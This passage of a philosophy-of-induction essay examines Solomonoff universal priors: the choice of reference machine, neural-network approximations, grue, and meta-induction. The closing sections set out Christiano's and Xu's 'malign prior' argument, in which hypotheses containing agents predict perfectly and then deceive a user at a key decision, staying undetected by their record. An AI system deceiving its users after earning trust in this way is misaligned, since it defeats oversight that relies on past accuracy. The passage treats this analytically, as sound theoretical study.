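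They also trained networks on sequences in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. An algorithm called context tree weighting can calculate the optimal forecasts for such data, so the networks could be checked against a known answer. The largest transformers and LSTMs matched it on sequences of 256 bits, which is good evidence that a network can learn to make the same forecasts as a Bayesian mixture. On sequences four times as long as the training sequences, the transformers did badly and the LSTMs did best.

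No one can calculate the optimal predictions for BrainPhoque's output, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper bound on the optimal predictor's loss. For each sequence, they took the program that produced it, removed redundant instructions, and calculated the negative logarithm of the shortened program's prior probability. On average, every network had a lower loss than this bound, and larger networks generally did better. This is impressive because the networks received only the output, while the bound was calculated from the program itself.

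However, the bound is loose, as Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge, so beating it doesn't show that a network is close to the universal prior. Suppose the shortened program has 60 bits and 1,023 other programs of the same length produce the same sequence. The bound is 60 bits, but the ideal loss is at most 50 bits. A network with a loss of 58 bits would beat the bound and still be at least 8 bits worse than the ideal.

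The researchers then took networks trained on BrainPhoque's output and tested them on other kinds of data. Transformers did best on 15 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic and reversing strings, though the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs did best on the sequences that context tree weighting can predict. For that test, the researchers retrained the networks on a version of BrainPhoque with two output symbols. BrainPhoque's output therefore contains some patterns that are useful for other data.

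It is harder to draw conclusions about other reference machines. On a sequence of 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17, a predictor that gives every symbol equal probability loses about 1,046 bits. Tromp's machine needs 893 bits to imitate Brainfuck. If BrainPhoque needed about as many to imitate Tromp's machine, the invariance theorem would allow a predictor using BrainPhoque's prior to lose about 893 bits more on a single sequence than one using the prior of Tromp's machine. Even a perfect copy of BrainPhoque's prior would then have almost no guarantee on the output of Tromp's machine at this length.

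How programs are sampled also matters. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that choosing instructions with unequal probabilities produced 137 times as many "interesting" programs. The resulting prior is still universal, since the random bits needn't come from a fair coin, but it belongs to a different reference machine. Adjusting the sampling to get more interesting programs therefore changes the reference machine to suit an idea of what is interesting.

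Later work has extended the method. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) changes how data is sampled. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) again uses a language similar to Brainfuck, in which programs can read random input, so a single program can represent a whole probability distribution. If most results come from one family of languages, their agreement shows little about how well a very different reference machine would do.

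In their review of this research, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue that a network trained to predict large and varied data implicitly learns to compress it by approximating Bayesian inference over the processes that generated it. They interpret existing results rather than test the universal prior further. According to Li and Teng, the review also emphasises that the theory still has to be extended to networks that can't represent the ideal predictor exactly or don't train perfectly.

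### Networks with random weights

A network may also favour some patterns before any training. Sterkenburg discusses an experiment by Mingard and colleagues (2025) on networks that compute Boolean functions, which take several yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. Such a function can be written as a list of its answers. With seven inputs, for example, the list has 128 bits, so there are 2^128 possible functions.

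Mingard and colleagues repeatedly set a network's weights at random and recorded which function it computed. This gives a prior over functions, in which a function's probability is how often random weights produce it. They found that this probability falls roughly as 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which saves space by replacing repeated chunks with references to earlier copies. Random weights should therefore produce a function with a complexity of 20 bits about 2^40 times as often as one with a complexity of 60 bits. The result depended little on how the researchers chose the random weights, and they report similar results with other complexity measures.

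This helps explain how a network that can represent very complicated functions might still learn simple ones. Among the functions that fit the training data, the network starts with a strong bias toward those with repetitive lists of answers. This bias helps if the true function is of that kind.

The experiment tested one type of network. Mingard and colleagues use Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is computable, as a proxy for the length of the shortest program, but the two can differ enormously. A short program can print a million binary digits of π, yet a Lempel–Ziv compressor can shorten them by almost nothing. A prior based on Lempel–Ziv complexity would therefore make those digits hardly more probable than a random sequence of the same length, whereas a universal prior on any ordinary universal machine would make them vastly more probable.

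Sterkenburg accepts that the match between the network's prior and this measure is interesting and possibly significant, but he objects to treating the measure as a stand-in for a single universal simplicity prior. Since shortness is relative to a coding scheme, every predictor favours simplicity by some standard. The finding is informative because it identifies a specific standard that people can compare with real data.

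### Every computable method approximates some universal prior

Sterkenburg has a more general objection to treating a successful approximation as evidence for the universal prior. For any computable prediction method, good or bad, we can design a universal machine that gives this method the codeword 0 and starts every other codeword with a 1 followed by a million zeros. An approximation that keeps only codewords of up to a million bits will contain only that method. As the limit rises, the approximation approaches the machine's universal prior.

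By this standard, a predictor that always assigns 50% approximates a universal prior, and so does one that predicts every run of zeros will end at bit 1,001. The claim that a successful predictor approximates *some* universal prior would have been just as true if the predictor had failed, so the predictor's success can't be evidence for it.

The objection is weaker if researchers name the machine in advance. For example, the claim that a network's forecasts are within 0.01 bits per symbol of BrainPhoque's prior on BrainPhoque's output is informative and could be false. But evidence for it would apply to BrainPhoque and the chosen limits, not to universal priors in general.

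Sterkenburg also doubts that the universal prior is much use as advice. Researchers who are told to approximate it still need to know which of infinitely many universal priors to choose, and which approximations will soon do well. The theoretical case for universal priors is that they are reliable on all computable sources, but any approximation that people can run loses that reliability. He thinks the advice then amounts to little more than a suggestion to include as many hypotheses as possible.

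### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior use the convergence reply to answer the worry that the choice of machine is arbitrary. When critics object that the prior is incomputable, they reply that people can approximate it. Neth argues that they can't rely on both answers, because computable approximations don't always converge.

The convergence theorem requires two priors to assign probability zero to the same events. Exact universal priors meet this condition, but computable priors may not. Putnam's argument shows that every computable prior assigns probability zero to some computable infinite sequence, and another computable prior may assign that sequence a positive probability. The theorem then does not guarantee that the two priors converge.

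The 10-bit approximations of A and B have this problem. B's approximation gives "zeros forever" a probability of zero, and A's does not. If the zeros never stop, the probability of each new zero gets close to 1 under A's approximation but is 50% under B's from bit 1,002 onward, and more data will never bring the two together. Neth cites Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart's theorem that whenever one prior gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give a positive probability to the two becoming as far apart as possible. Here, the probability that the zeros go on forever gets close to 1 under A's approximation and stays at zero under B's.

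Two people who use the same machine could also disagree permanently. If one approximates B's prior with a limit of 10 bits and the other uses 12, only the second approximation includes "zeros forever". People therefore have to agree on how to approximate the prior as well as on a reference machine.

If all acceptable approximations had to rule out the same events, they would all give probability zero to some of the same computable sequences. The universal prior was supposed to avoid assumptions of this kind.

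The dilemma is about guarantees, and many pairs of approximations may still agree well in practice. If two Bayesian approximations both include the true source, their forecasts converge to the true source's probabilities with probability one, even if they differ about many other hypotheses. Someone who can list the hypotheses each one includes may therefore have good reason to expect agreement, but no such list is available for a large neural network.

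Neth considers the possible response that a person's real probabilities are those of an exact universal prior and the approximation is just a tool for calculating them, much as people use 3.14159 in place of π. He replies that a person or a machine can probably only represent and act on a computable prior, so it isn't clear what would make the exact prior theirs.

The comparison with π is also weak because we can calculate how far 3.14159 is from π, but not how far an approximation is from the universal prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that if an approximation is off by at most ε_t at step t, the sum of these errors is added to Solomonoff's bound. The guarantee would survive if the sum were finite. But no computable predictor can keep it finite on every computable sequence, because its forecasts would then converge to the correct ones on all of them, which Putnam's argument rules out.

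### What the ideal can still guide

Defenders can accept much of this and still value the universal prior as a standard to aim at. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" for induction, and Ebtekar and colleagues describe it as a formal optimum for inference with unlimited computation. Philosophers use ideals of rationality similarly, although no human could satisfy them.

The ideal gave the BrainPhoque researchers a reason to train on the output of random programs, and it helped them decide how to handle programs that stop early so that the network would be trained toward the right forecasts. It also implied that more steps, longer programs and larger networks should allow a better approximation. Li and Teng's results also offer practical guidance for data that matters but is rare in training. Adding more of it increases its weight and reduces the error that a small average loss could hide.

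This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a source of ideas, and Sterkenburg accepts that researchers may have drawn inspiration from it. But the theory didn't determine which language to use or which programs were interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that their machine needn't give high probability to the tasks people care about, and they hope to find one that does, which means looking for a prior that suits human problems.

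The tests support the narrower claim that a particular simplicity bias suits particular data. An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows why both the bias and the data have to be specified. Suppose an unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range, and we have seen it return 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The 19^16 functions that fit are split evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, so the answer is 0. However, a cubic formula (using arithmetic that wraps around at 19) also fits all three observations and gives 9. A preference for straight lines does well if the true function returns its input and badly if it is the cubic. It would also do badly on a function that rounds down to the nearest ten, although people would call that function simple too.

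To test the narrower claim, researchers would choose the bias and the kind of data in advance, then compare the results with those from a different bias. If networks trained on BrainPhoque's output beat otherwise identical networks trained on another machine's output, that would be evidence for BrainPhoque on the tasks tested.

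## Whether past success supports future predictions

Most people would expect a predictor that has done very well on new data to keep doing well. That expectation relies on more than the predictor's record, because machines A and B can have identical records until they first disagree.

### A perfect record on both machines

In the two-hypothesis example, A and B are tied after a thousand zeros, and one more zero favours A by 128 to 1. But on a third machine, C, "2,000 zeros, then ones" takes 5 bits and "zeros forever" takes 12.

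| Machine | Total loss after 1,000 zeros | Probability of a zero at bit 1,001 | Total loss after 1,001 zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 99.2% | 0.01 bits |
| B | 0 | 0.8% | 7.01 bits |
| C | 0 | 100% | 0 |

C's record is now slightly better than A's, because C gave no weight to a switch at bit 1,001. An evaluator who always trusts the machine with the best record would therefore follow C, which gives a probability of less than 1% to a zero at bit 2,001. If that bit is a zero too, C falls 7 bits behind A, but a machine that gives a high probability to a switch after 3,000 zeros still has a perfect record. However long the record gets, some machine fits all of it and predicts a change at the next bit.

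The record does provide some evidence for A once the evaluator has a hyperprior. Suppose A gets half the weight, B a quarter, C an eighth, the machine that favours a switch after 3,000 zeros a sixteenth, and so on. A's share is still 50% after a thousand zeros. It rises to about 66% after a zero at bit 1,001 and to about 80% after a zero at bit 2,001. But if the other half of the weight went to a machine that favours a switch after a million zeros, A's share would stay at about 50% for the first million bits. How quickly success raises A's share therefore depends on weights the evaluator chose before seeing any data.

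### Green and grue

Goodman raised the same problem in 1955 with the word "grue", in his "new riddle of induction". Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds and all of them were green. An emerald is grue if it is one of those thousand and green, or if it is examined later and blue. All thousand emeralds are both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support both the prediction that the next one will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

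Neth describes the hope that Solomonoff's method would settle the riddle. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while his program for ten zeros followed by ones has to count and takes six. A prior based on Python would therefore favour more zeros. But on gruesome machines like B, the program that prints only zeros is the longer one. Goodman had made the same objection to the claim that green is simpler than grue. Neth argues that without a principled reason to reject gruesome machines, the theory gives no reason to expect another zero.

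Even people who agree on a machine can make different predictions from the same observations if they encode them differently. Suppose two people use machine A to predict the colour of the next emerald. One writes 0 for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one. The other writes 0 for a grue emerald and 1 for any other. Both have a record of a thousand zeros, and A gives a probability of 99.2% that the next digit is a zero, so the first person expects a green emerald and the second a blue one.

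Goodman himself suggested favouring terms that people have already used in many successful predictions, which he called "entrenched". Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers building on this idea but calls it speculative. Favouring entrenched terms would favour Python over B, since hardly anyone has predicted anything with a language like B. However, people who had always spoken of grue would have made equally accurate predictions so far, and grue would be entrenched for them.

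### The argument from past success

In online discussions of Solomonoff induction, people often admit that nobody has proved that shorter programs are more likely to be right, but defend the preference for them because heuristics of this kind have worked well so far. The essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* asks why we should expect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, to work tomorrow if our reason to trust it is that it worked on past problems.

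The question goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. He argued that we can't justify projecting past patterns into the future on the grounds that it has worked before, because that argument also projects a past pattern into the future.

Machines A and B illustrate the circularity. Suppose someone keeps a separate record of how well the preference for short programs has done, writing 0 for each success and 1 for each failure, and the first thousand digits are all zeros. Someone who uses A to predict the next digit will conclude that the preference will almost certainly succeed again, while someone who uses B will conclude that it is about to fail. The record is itself data, and predicting how any data will continue requires a prior.

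Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, describes the same circle for priors in general. He sees two limits to the common Bayesian reply that enough evidence will wash out the influence of the prior. Some priors never learn at all, such as one that gives every sequence of a given length the same probability and so always predicts 50%. And for any finite amount of evidence, some prior is biased enough to outweigh it. Exact universal priors avoid the first problem because they all eventually learn any computable pattern, but they are still subject to the second, as machine C shows.

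### Circular support and consistency checks

The philosopher Wesley Salmon showed how little a circular argument can prove. An imaginary "counter-inductivist" expects whatever has happened so far to stop happening. This policy has failed again and again, which by its own rule is a reason to expect it to succeed next time. The argument that induction will keep working because it has worked so far is circular in the same way.

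Even so, checking a method against its own record can be useful. Suppose a forecaster makes a thousand predictions and gives each a 90% chance of being right. If those probabilities are correct, about 100 predictions should fail, give or take 20. If 400 fail, the forecasts have failed by the forecaster's own standard, and we can see this without a rival theory. A prior can fail this kind of check too. If bit 1,001 is a zero, B assigned a probability of less than 1% to what happened.

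Passing the check removes one reason for doubt, but it can't show that the next prediction is right, because incompatible methods can both pass. For example, A and B both pass for the first thousand bits. Induction and counter-induction each support their own use given the history we have, although each would have counted against its own use if its record had been the opposite.

*My Kind of Reflection*, a sequel to the earlier essay, defends using induction to judge whether induction will keep working, and using Occam's razor to conclude that the razor works because the universe is fundamentally simple. This is a reasonable consistency check, since it would have been worrying if the best explanation of the razor's success had implied that the success was about to end. But a user of machine B would find exactly that, because on B the shortest explanation of the thousand zeros implies that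 they stop now. The argument therefore reassures people who already prefer ordinary simplicity but gives others no reason to adopt that preference.

### Whether the theory justifies Occam's razor

A mathematical proof that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth would make the track record unnecessary. Some writers on Solomonoff induction suggest that the theory provides one. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, sets out the argument:

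1. Universal priors have a distinctive preference for simplicity, because they give more probability to data with shorter programs.
2. Universal priors are reliable, because their predictions converge to the true probabilities in essentially every case.
3. Therefore, predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

Sterkenburg objects that both premises look more impressive than they are. By the theorem of Wood and colleagues, universal priors are Bayesian mixtures of all the hypotheses that a computer can approximate from below, which Sterkenburg calls "effective". So the first premise is equivalent to the claim that these predictors assume that the source of the data is effective. In the second premise, "in essentially every case" means "whenever the source is effective". Together, the premises show only that predictors that assume an effective source are reliable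 if the source is effective.

Any Bayesian mixture that includes the true source has the same kind of reliability, because the loss bound from dominance holds whatever made the source's weight large or small. For "zeros forever", the bound is 5 bits on machine A and 12 bits on machine B. A gives more weight to the pattern most people find simple and B gives more weight to the switch, but both mixtures dominate "zeros forever", so their predictions converge if the zeros continue. In his later paper, Sterkenburg says it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to dominance as an explanation of good prediction.

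If the zeros continue, A's 5-bit guarantee is better than B's 12-bit one, so the preference for simplicity helps A. If the data switch to ones after a thousand zeros, B has the 5-bit guarantee and A has the 12-bit one. The preference helps when the sources people meet tend to have short programs on the machine they chose, which is a claim about the world that the theorem doesn't prove.

Sterkenburg also considers whether "simple" could mean something that doesn't depend on the machine. Any finite string has a short program on some machine, so a machine-independent notion could apply only to infinite sequences. It would mean roughly that some effective hypothesis fits the sequence in the long run, and calling all such sequences simple would need a further argument. This notion would also make "zeros forever" and "1,000 zeros, then ones" equally simple, so it could not help predict bit 1,001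 after 1,000 zeros.

### Reichenbach's vindication

Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody could prove induction reliable, but he tried to show that it succeeds if any method does. His version of induction, the straight rule, uses an event's observed frequency as the estimate of its long-run frequency. After 700 ones in 1,000 bits, the estimate for ones is 70%. If the frequency approaches a limit, the rule's estimates will converge to it. If there is no limit, Reichenbach argued, no method could find one, so nobody loses by using the rule.

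Sterkenburg reviews several weaknesses in this argument. One is that infinitely many other rules also converge to the limit. For example, suppose a rule adds 300/n to the observed frequency after n bits, with a maximum of 100%. After 700 ones in 1,000 bits, its estimate is 100%, while Reichenbach's rule gives 70%. After a million bits, the addition is only 0.03 percentage points, so in the long run this rule is as good as Reichenbach's. The argument therefore supports both rules equally, despite their different estimates after 1,000 bits.

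A more damaging problem is that prediction can succeed when no limiting frequency exists. In a sequence of one zero, two ones, four zeros, eight ones, and so on, the proportion of ones swings forever between about one third and two thirds, yet a short program predicts every bit.

A universal prior would learn this sequence. Sterkenburg points out that the loss bound from dominance resembles Reichenbach's idea, because the bound compares the prior with every computable predictor and holds for any source. Computability is a more plausible restriction on the methods people can devise than on nature. If every available method is computable, the universal prior will do about as well as the best of them in the long run.

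The universal prior is incomputable, so it isn't an available method in this sense, and Sterkenburg concludes that the vindication fails as it stands. Even if it succeeded, it would not determine which machine to use, because A, B and C all come within a fixed number of bits of any computable predictor. Reichenbach's argument supports using some universal prior but gives no reason to prefer one over another, just as it gives no reason to prefer the straight rule over the rule that adds 300/n.

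### Schurz's meta-induction

Another objection to Reichenbach is that a clairvoyant might predict perfectly even in a world too irregular for induction. Reichenbach replied that an inductivist would notice the clairvoyant's success and start to rely on the clairvoyant's predictions, but he never showed that this could work in general. Schurz developed the idea into a precise method called meta-induction, which applies induction to the track records of prediction methods.

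The meta-inductivist can see the predictions of a finite pool of m methods, which can include scientists, clairvoyants and people who guess. Each prediction earns a score between 0 and 1. Copying the method with the best record can fail badly. Suppose one method always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of what the copied method predicts. The meta-inductivist is then wrong every time, while at least one of the two methods is right at least half the time.

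Schurz's meta-inductivist therefore predicts a weighted average of all the methods' predictions. After n rounds, a method with a total score of S gets a weight proportional to e^(ηS), where η = √(8 ln m/(n + 1)). For the usual kinds of score, he shows that on every possible sequence:

best method's average score − meta-inductivist's average score ≤ 1.77 · √(ln m / n)

With ten methods, the shortfall is at most 0.085 after 1,000 predictions and 0.0085 after 100,000. The theorem assumes nothing about the world, so it avoids Hume's circle. Schurz then observes that scientific induction has done better than its rivals in the past, and concludes that people have good reason to keep favouring it.

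Log loss allows a stronger result. Sterkenburg shows that if ordinary Bayesian updating starts from a hyperprior with equal weights on the m methods in the pool, its total loss is at most log₂ m bits above that of the best method.

If an evaluator applies the method to machines A and B, each has a weight of 1/2 after a thousand zeros, and the forecast for another zero is 50%. If a zero appears, the forecast's loss is exactly one bit, and A's weight rises to 128/129. The guarantee holds, but it doesn't help the evaluator predict bit 1,001.

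Bakshi (2025) turns this tie into a general objection in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*. At any stage, many "Goodman methods" have made the same predictions as induction but will make different ones later. They have the same success rate as induction, so meta-induction can't single induction out. Bakshi also asks how to identify the inductive method before checking its record, and notes that Schurz's 372-page book spends less than two pages on the step from meta-induction to ordinary induction. Henderson (2023) challenges the same step in *Crossing Levels*.

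Sterkenburg answers the identification problem by treating induction as the scientific method in general, competing with approaches such as horoscopes. At that level, it is plausible that induction has the better record. But A and B have identical records, so the comparison with horoscopes doesn't help anyone choose between them.

The choice of pool can also determine the forecast. Suppose the pool contains A, B and 1,022 machines that predict later switches. After a thousand zeros, only B predicts a change at the next bit, so the forecast for another zero is 99.9%. If the pool instead contains A and 1,023 variants of B, which all predict a switch after a thousand zeros but differ in their later predictions, the forecast for another zero is about 0.9%. In both cases, the total loss is guaranteed to be at most 10 bits above that of the best machine in the pool.

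The pool can't include every universal machine, since equal weights are impossible for an infinite pool. Schurz defends a finite pool by arguing that people can only consider finitely many methods. But people can keep proposing new methods, and Sterkenburg (2019), in a companion paper to *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that covers a growing pool. Schurz has extended his results to some growing pools, but a new machine built to match the record so far would still need a starting weight.

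Sterkenburg thinks Schurz's argument goes a long way but justifies relying on science only "for now". Schurz accepts that new evidence could change the recommendation and compares this with the confirmation of scientific theories, which is always open to revision. He takes more seriously a second version of the worry, that the recommendation covers only the next event. In response, he extends the method to predictions about the distant future, but acknowledges that claims meant to hold forever need further principles. For an evaluator of universal priors, A's success at bit 1,001 can therefore justify giving it more weight than B without showing that the zeros will never end.

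### The prior as a stated assumption

Sterkenburg calls the conditional view the establishment view among Bayesians and associates it with the philosopher Colin Howson, among others. On this view, a prior is an assumption about which patterns will continue, so predictions are justified only to the extent that the assumption is.

Sterkenburg draws a parallel with machine learning, where every method does well in some circumstances and badly in others. He thinks researchers should work out which assumptions their methods rely on and which kinds of data suit those methods, instead of trying to approximate a universal predictor.

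For a universal prior, this means treating the machine as a claim about the situation. As in Solomonoff's defence of subjectivity, someone who uses B needs knowledge that supports it. Suppose that, of 50 similar devices on record, 40 switched after a thousand zeros and 10 never did. Laplace's rule gives the next device a 41/52 chance of switching, or about 79%. On a machine that reflected this, the program for the switch would be about 2 bits shorter than the one for zeros forever. B makes it 7 bits shorter, which is more than the records support, while A favours zeros forever, which the records make less likely.

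This reasoning also uses induction, because it assumes that the new device resembles the old ones. Under the conditional view, that assumption remains, but it has the advantage of being about a particular kind of device, so people can look for reasons to doubt it, such as a different manufacturer or a new design.

Such background knowledge can support a prediction that has no track record yet. Bakshi describes Marie Curie's inference that radium chloride would have the same crystal form as barium chloride. John Norton's "material theory" holds that local facts justify an induction. According to Norton, a principle about crystals made Curie's inference a good one. Meta-induction would not have selected it at the time, because the inference did not yet have a better record than its rivals.

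The conditional view does not justify a prediction to someone with no relevant knowledge. If all anyone knows about a device is that it has printed a thousand zeros, A and B are different assumptions about it, and the view provides no further reason to choose A.

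## Hypotheses that predict well in order to mislead later

Machine B predicts a switch at bit 1,001 only because of how someone designed it. In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior may also give a lot of weight to hypotheses in which intelligent agents produce the predictions. These agents predict well until an important decision depends on their predictions, and then deliberately mislead whoever is using the prior.

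Nobody can go through the programs in a universal prior to check whether any of them predict well in order to mislead later. Christiano instead tries to infer what some of them would print from what the agents inside them would choose to do. Mark Xu explains the argument step by step in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

### How a short program could contain agents

A universal prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a program that does far more computation than necessary can still have a high weight. Xu considers several programs that predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and the room around them. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and picks out the keyboard. The second may be shorter, because the early universe may be easier to describe than a room with a person in it. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have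 some reason to simulate ours, and prints what they send.

Xu compares this last route to a trick in an imaginary version of Python where every letter of code has to appear ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to type "exec" with each letter repeated, followed by the ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If the new language had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacks, most of the shortest programs would bypass it. Similarly, the shortest program that makes a given prediction might do so by simulating somebody else's universe.

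Universes can have very short descriptions. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid is live or dead, and its next state depends only on its current state and the number of live neighbours. Programmers have written the game in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. Xu starts with the 6-byte version, which a friend of his thinks contains about 4 bytes of information. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for a rule that reads the output, such as "print the state of this cell at regular intervals". He puts the total at about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

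The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu's reference points are a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game, and neither is close to intelligent life.

Suppose agents evolve in such a universe. They might discover that its laws are simple and realise that some short program simulates it and prints what happens at a particular place. That program is one of the hypotheses in a universal prior. If someone in another universe uses the prior to make an important decision, agents who control that place can influence the decision.

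To have any influence, the agents first have to match what the user has already observed, since otherwise Bayes' rule eliminates their hypothesis. They would therefore work out what the user has seen, reproduce it, and keep predicting accurately until the user has to make the decision. Xu's example is a decision about which program to write and run next, where the agents might want the user to run one that serves their own aims.

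A program that predicts correctly and then misleads doesn't have to be longer than one that just predicts correctly, because it doesn't need to include instructions to mislead. The program here contains only some laws, a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output, and the agents come up with the plan themselves. Their hypothesis does lose weight if most agents would choose not to interfere. If one civilisation in a thousand would interfere, the loss is about 10 bits.

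### Why an excellent record would not expose them

Identical predictions leave the odds between two hypotheses unchanged, as with A and B. Suppose the agents' hypothesis starts with a billion times the weight of an honest one, a lead of about 30 bits. After both make the same million correct predictions, it still has a billion times the weight, so it determines the forecast when the decision comes.

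A large lead would let the agents mislead the user more than once. If they give a 10% probability to an event that happens, and the honest hypothesis gives it nearly 100%, they lose 3.3 bits of their lead. They could do this nine times before using up a 30-bit lead. They would lose nothing by lying about an option that the user then rejects, because no outcome would test the prediction.

Solomonoff's error bound still applies, and the honest hypothesis would eventually outweigh the misleading ones. But if the honest hypothesis is 650 bits long, the bound allows a total squared error of about 225. A completely wrong prediction adds just 1 to that total, and the agents may need only one such prediction.

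Success at earlier important decisions would be slight evidence against a hypothesis in which agents predict well in order to mislead later. If the hypothesis gave a 10% chance of interference at each of 20 such decisions and none occurred, it would lose about 3 bits relative to a hypothesis that predicted no interference. It would lose nothing if the agents were waiting for one particular later decision.

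### The comparison in bits

The main competitor is the direct hypothesis, which simulates our own universe and reads off the user's data. If the data come from a camera, the direct hypothesis has to specify the laws of physics, where and when to find the camera, and how to turn its state into bits. Specifying the camera's location and time could take many bits. If the history of the observable universe is divided into regions of one cubic metre lasting one second each, there are roughly 10^98 of them, so identifying one by simply numbering them takes about 326 bits.

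The agents' hypothesis has four costs:

- the laws of their universe, including its starting state
- the output channel, meaning the rule that reads bits from their universe and the chance that they guess it correctly
- the chance that they decide to interfere
- the choice of target, meaning the data they imitate

The agents have to divide their influence among the sets of data they target. If they divide it equally among a million sets, each gets a millionth of the weight, a penalty of about 20 bits.

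One might expect the target to cost the agents as much as the direct hypothesis pays in total, since they also have to pick out our universe and the camera in it. However, they can ignore data that nobody uses for decisions. Most of those 10^98 places are empty space. If a billion of them contained cameras connected to a universal prior, choosing among the cameras would take 30 bits instead of 326. The agents' hypothesis therefore has more weight than the direct one when:

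saving on the target > cost of their universe + cost of the output channel + cost of deciding to interfere

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the comparison works. D and E are two universal machines.

| Illustrative cost in bits | Machine D | Machine E |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: laws of physics | 300 | 300 |
| Direct: finding and reading the camera | 350 | 350 |
| Direct: total | 650 | 650 |
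| Agents: laws of their universe | 100 | 180 |
| Agents: output channel | 60 | 60 |
| Agents: deciding to interfere | 10 | 10 |
| Agents: choosing this camera | 450 | 470 |
| Agents: total | 620 | 720 |

On D, the agents' hypothesis needs 200 fewer bits than the direct hypothesis for the target but 170 more for everything else. It leads by 30 bits, so the odds are about a billion to 1 in its favour. On E, the agents' universe takes 80 more bits to describe than on D and the target takes 20 more, so the direct hypothesis leads by 70 bits.

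By the equivalence between machines and weights, some universal machine gives 99% of the weight to the direct hypothesis, and another gives 99% to a program with misleading agents, so the argument can't hold for every universal prior. This doesn't solve the problem, because designing the first machine would require already knowing the direct hypothesis. Switching from D to E might not help either, since a different universe with agents could have a short program on E.

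Estimates differ widely. Christiano finds it plausible that agents have more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight, once we set aside programs that do nothing interesting. That is a penalty of at most 20 or 30 bits, while Xu estimates 128 bits for the universe and its output rule, with a range that goes up to 8,000. Christiano agrees that the additive constants determine the answer. Most theorems about universal priors can't settle the question because they hold only up to such constants.

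The agents' advantage depends on the difference in description length between the two hypotheses, which the size of the record doesn't determine. Xu also points out that the data behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, which makes the agents' universe look tiny by comparison. But a megabyte of observations can have a much shorter description, such as some physical laws and an address, and the agents have to match the same megabyte.

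### Why the agents have to guess the machine

The agents can't see which reference machine the user has chosen, yet it determines how much weight their hypothesis has. Xu suggests that they would concentrate on users whose machine gives the agents' universe a short program, since they could hardly influence anyone else. (This explains why the target costs 20 more bits on E in the table. Agents whose universe has a long description on E would put less effort into imitating data for E's users.)

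He guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, so ignoring the rest would save the agents 20 to 30 bits. He adds 10 bits by assuming that they care about only one decision in a thousand. The total, 30 to 40 bits, is much less than the 128 bits he estimates for their universe and its output rule. To save more than 128 bits, the agents would have to get most of the saving from ignoring places where nobody uses a universal prior.

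The user could try to make the machine hard to guess, for instance by letting very precise historical details determine it. The agents would then have to simulate that history accurately to identify the machine. If they couldn't, they would lose the 20 to 30 bits. With the invented numbers for machine D, a loss of 30 bits would cancel their lead. Xu notes that this defence assumes accurate simulation is difficult for all such agents. It also assumes that agents in different universes can't cooperate by having each group cover the machines that favour it.

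### Whether agents can control an output they cannot see

Some critics accept that a universal prior contains agents but deny that misleading agents make up most of it. Their main objection is that the agents have no way to send a deliberate message. A program writes its predictions on a tape that nothing inside the simulated universe can read, so the agents could learn all the laws of their universe without finding out which events affect the tape, or whether a given event writes a 1 or a 0. For every program that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally short one writes a 0.

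Christiano answers that the agents can guess, and only need to do better than the direct hypothesis. Very few simple rules would read the pixels of a particular camera on Earth, which nobody designed to be easy to find. The agents can look for places that simple rules are likely to read, such as the cells where their universe began or the events with the highest energy. They can also put the same message in many of these places.

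The symmetry between 1 and 0 is only a small obstacle for the agents. Suppose the user has observed 0100 and the agents want the next prediction to be a 1. They write 01001. A rule that swaps the digits prints 10110, which conflicts with the user's first observation, so Bayes' rule eliminates it. The agents lose one bit, the half of their weight that belongs to such rules, but those rules can't push the user's prediction toward 0.

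A related worry is that agents evolve late, so a rule that reads a cell from the beginning would print a great deal before anyone could control it. However, the rule could start much later, since some enormous numbers have short descriptions, or it could wait for a pattern that only agents would produce. The direct hypothesis also needs a starting time, because the universe existed for billions of years before the camera did.

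Even if the agents can send a message, they may not want to. Critics point out that if the agents believe someone runs their universe because its predictions have been accurate, a false prediction could end their world. Christiano replies that there may be no simulation to stop, because the user may only be reasoning about what a universal prior contains. But then the agents affect the decision only if the user's reasoning correctly anticipates what they would do. Christiano acknowledges that the argument fails if no agents treat this possible influence as a reason to act.

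Studying other universes would also take computing power that the agents could use for something else. Xu replies that they would only have to do much of this work once, and could use the results for many targets.

Different groups of agents might want opposite things, so their efforts could cancel out. Xu thinks that a single simple universe may dominate any given decision, because weight falls so quickly with length. If 100 universes had equal weight, each could interfere 1% of the time to avoid getting in each other's way. Exactly one would then act about 37% of the time, and none would act about as often. This requires each group to refrain from acting more often.

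### A competitor without agents

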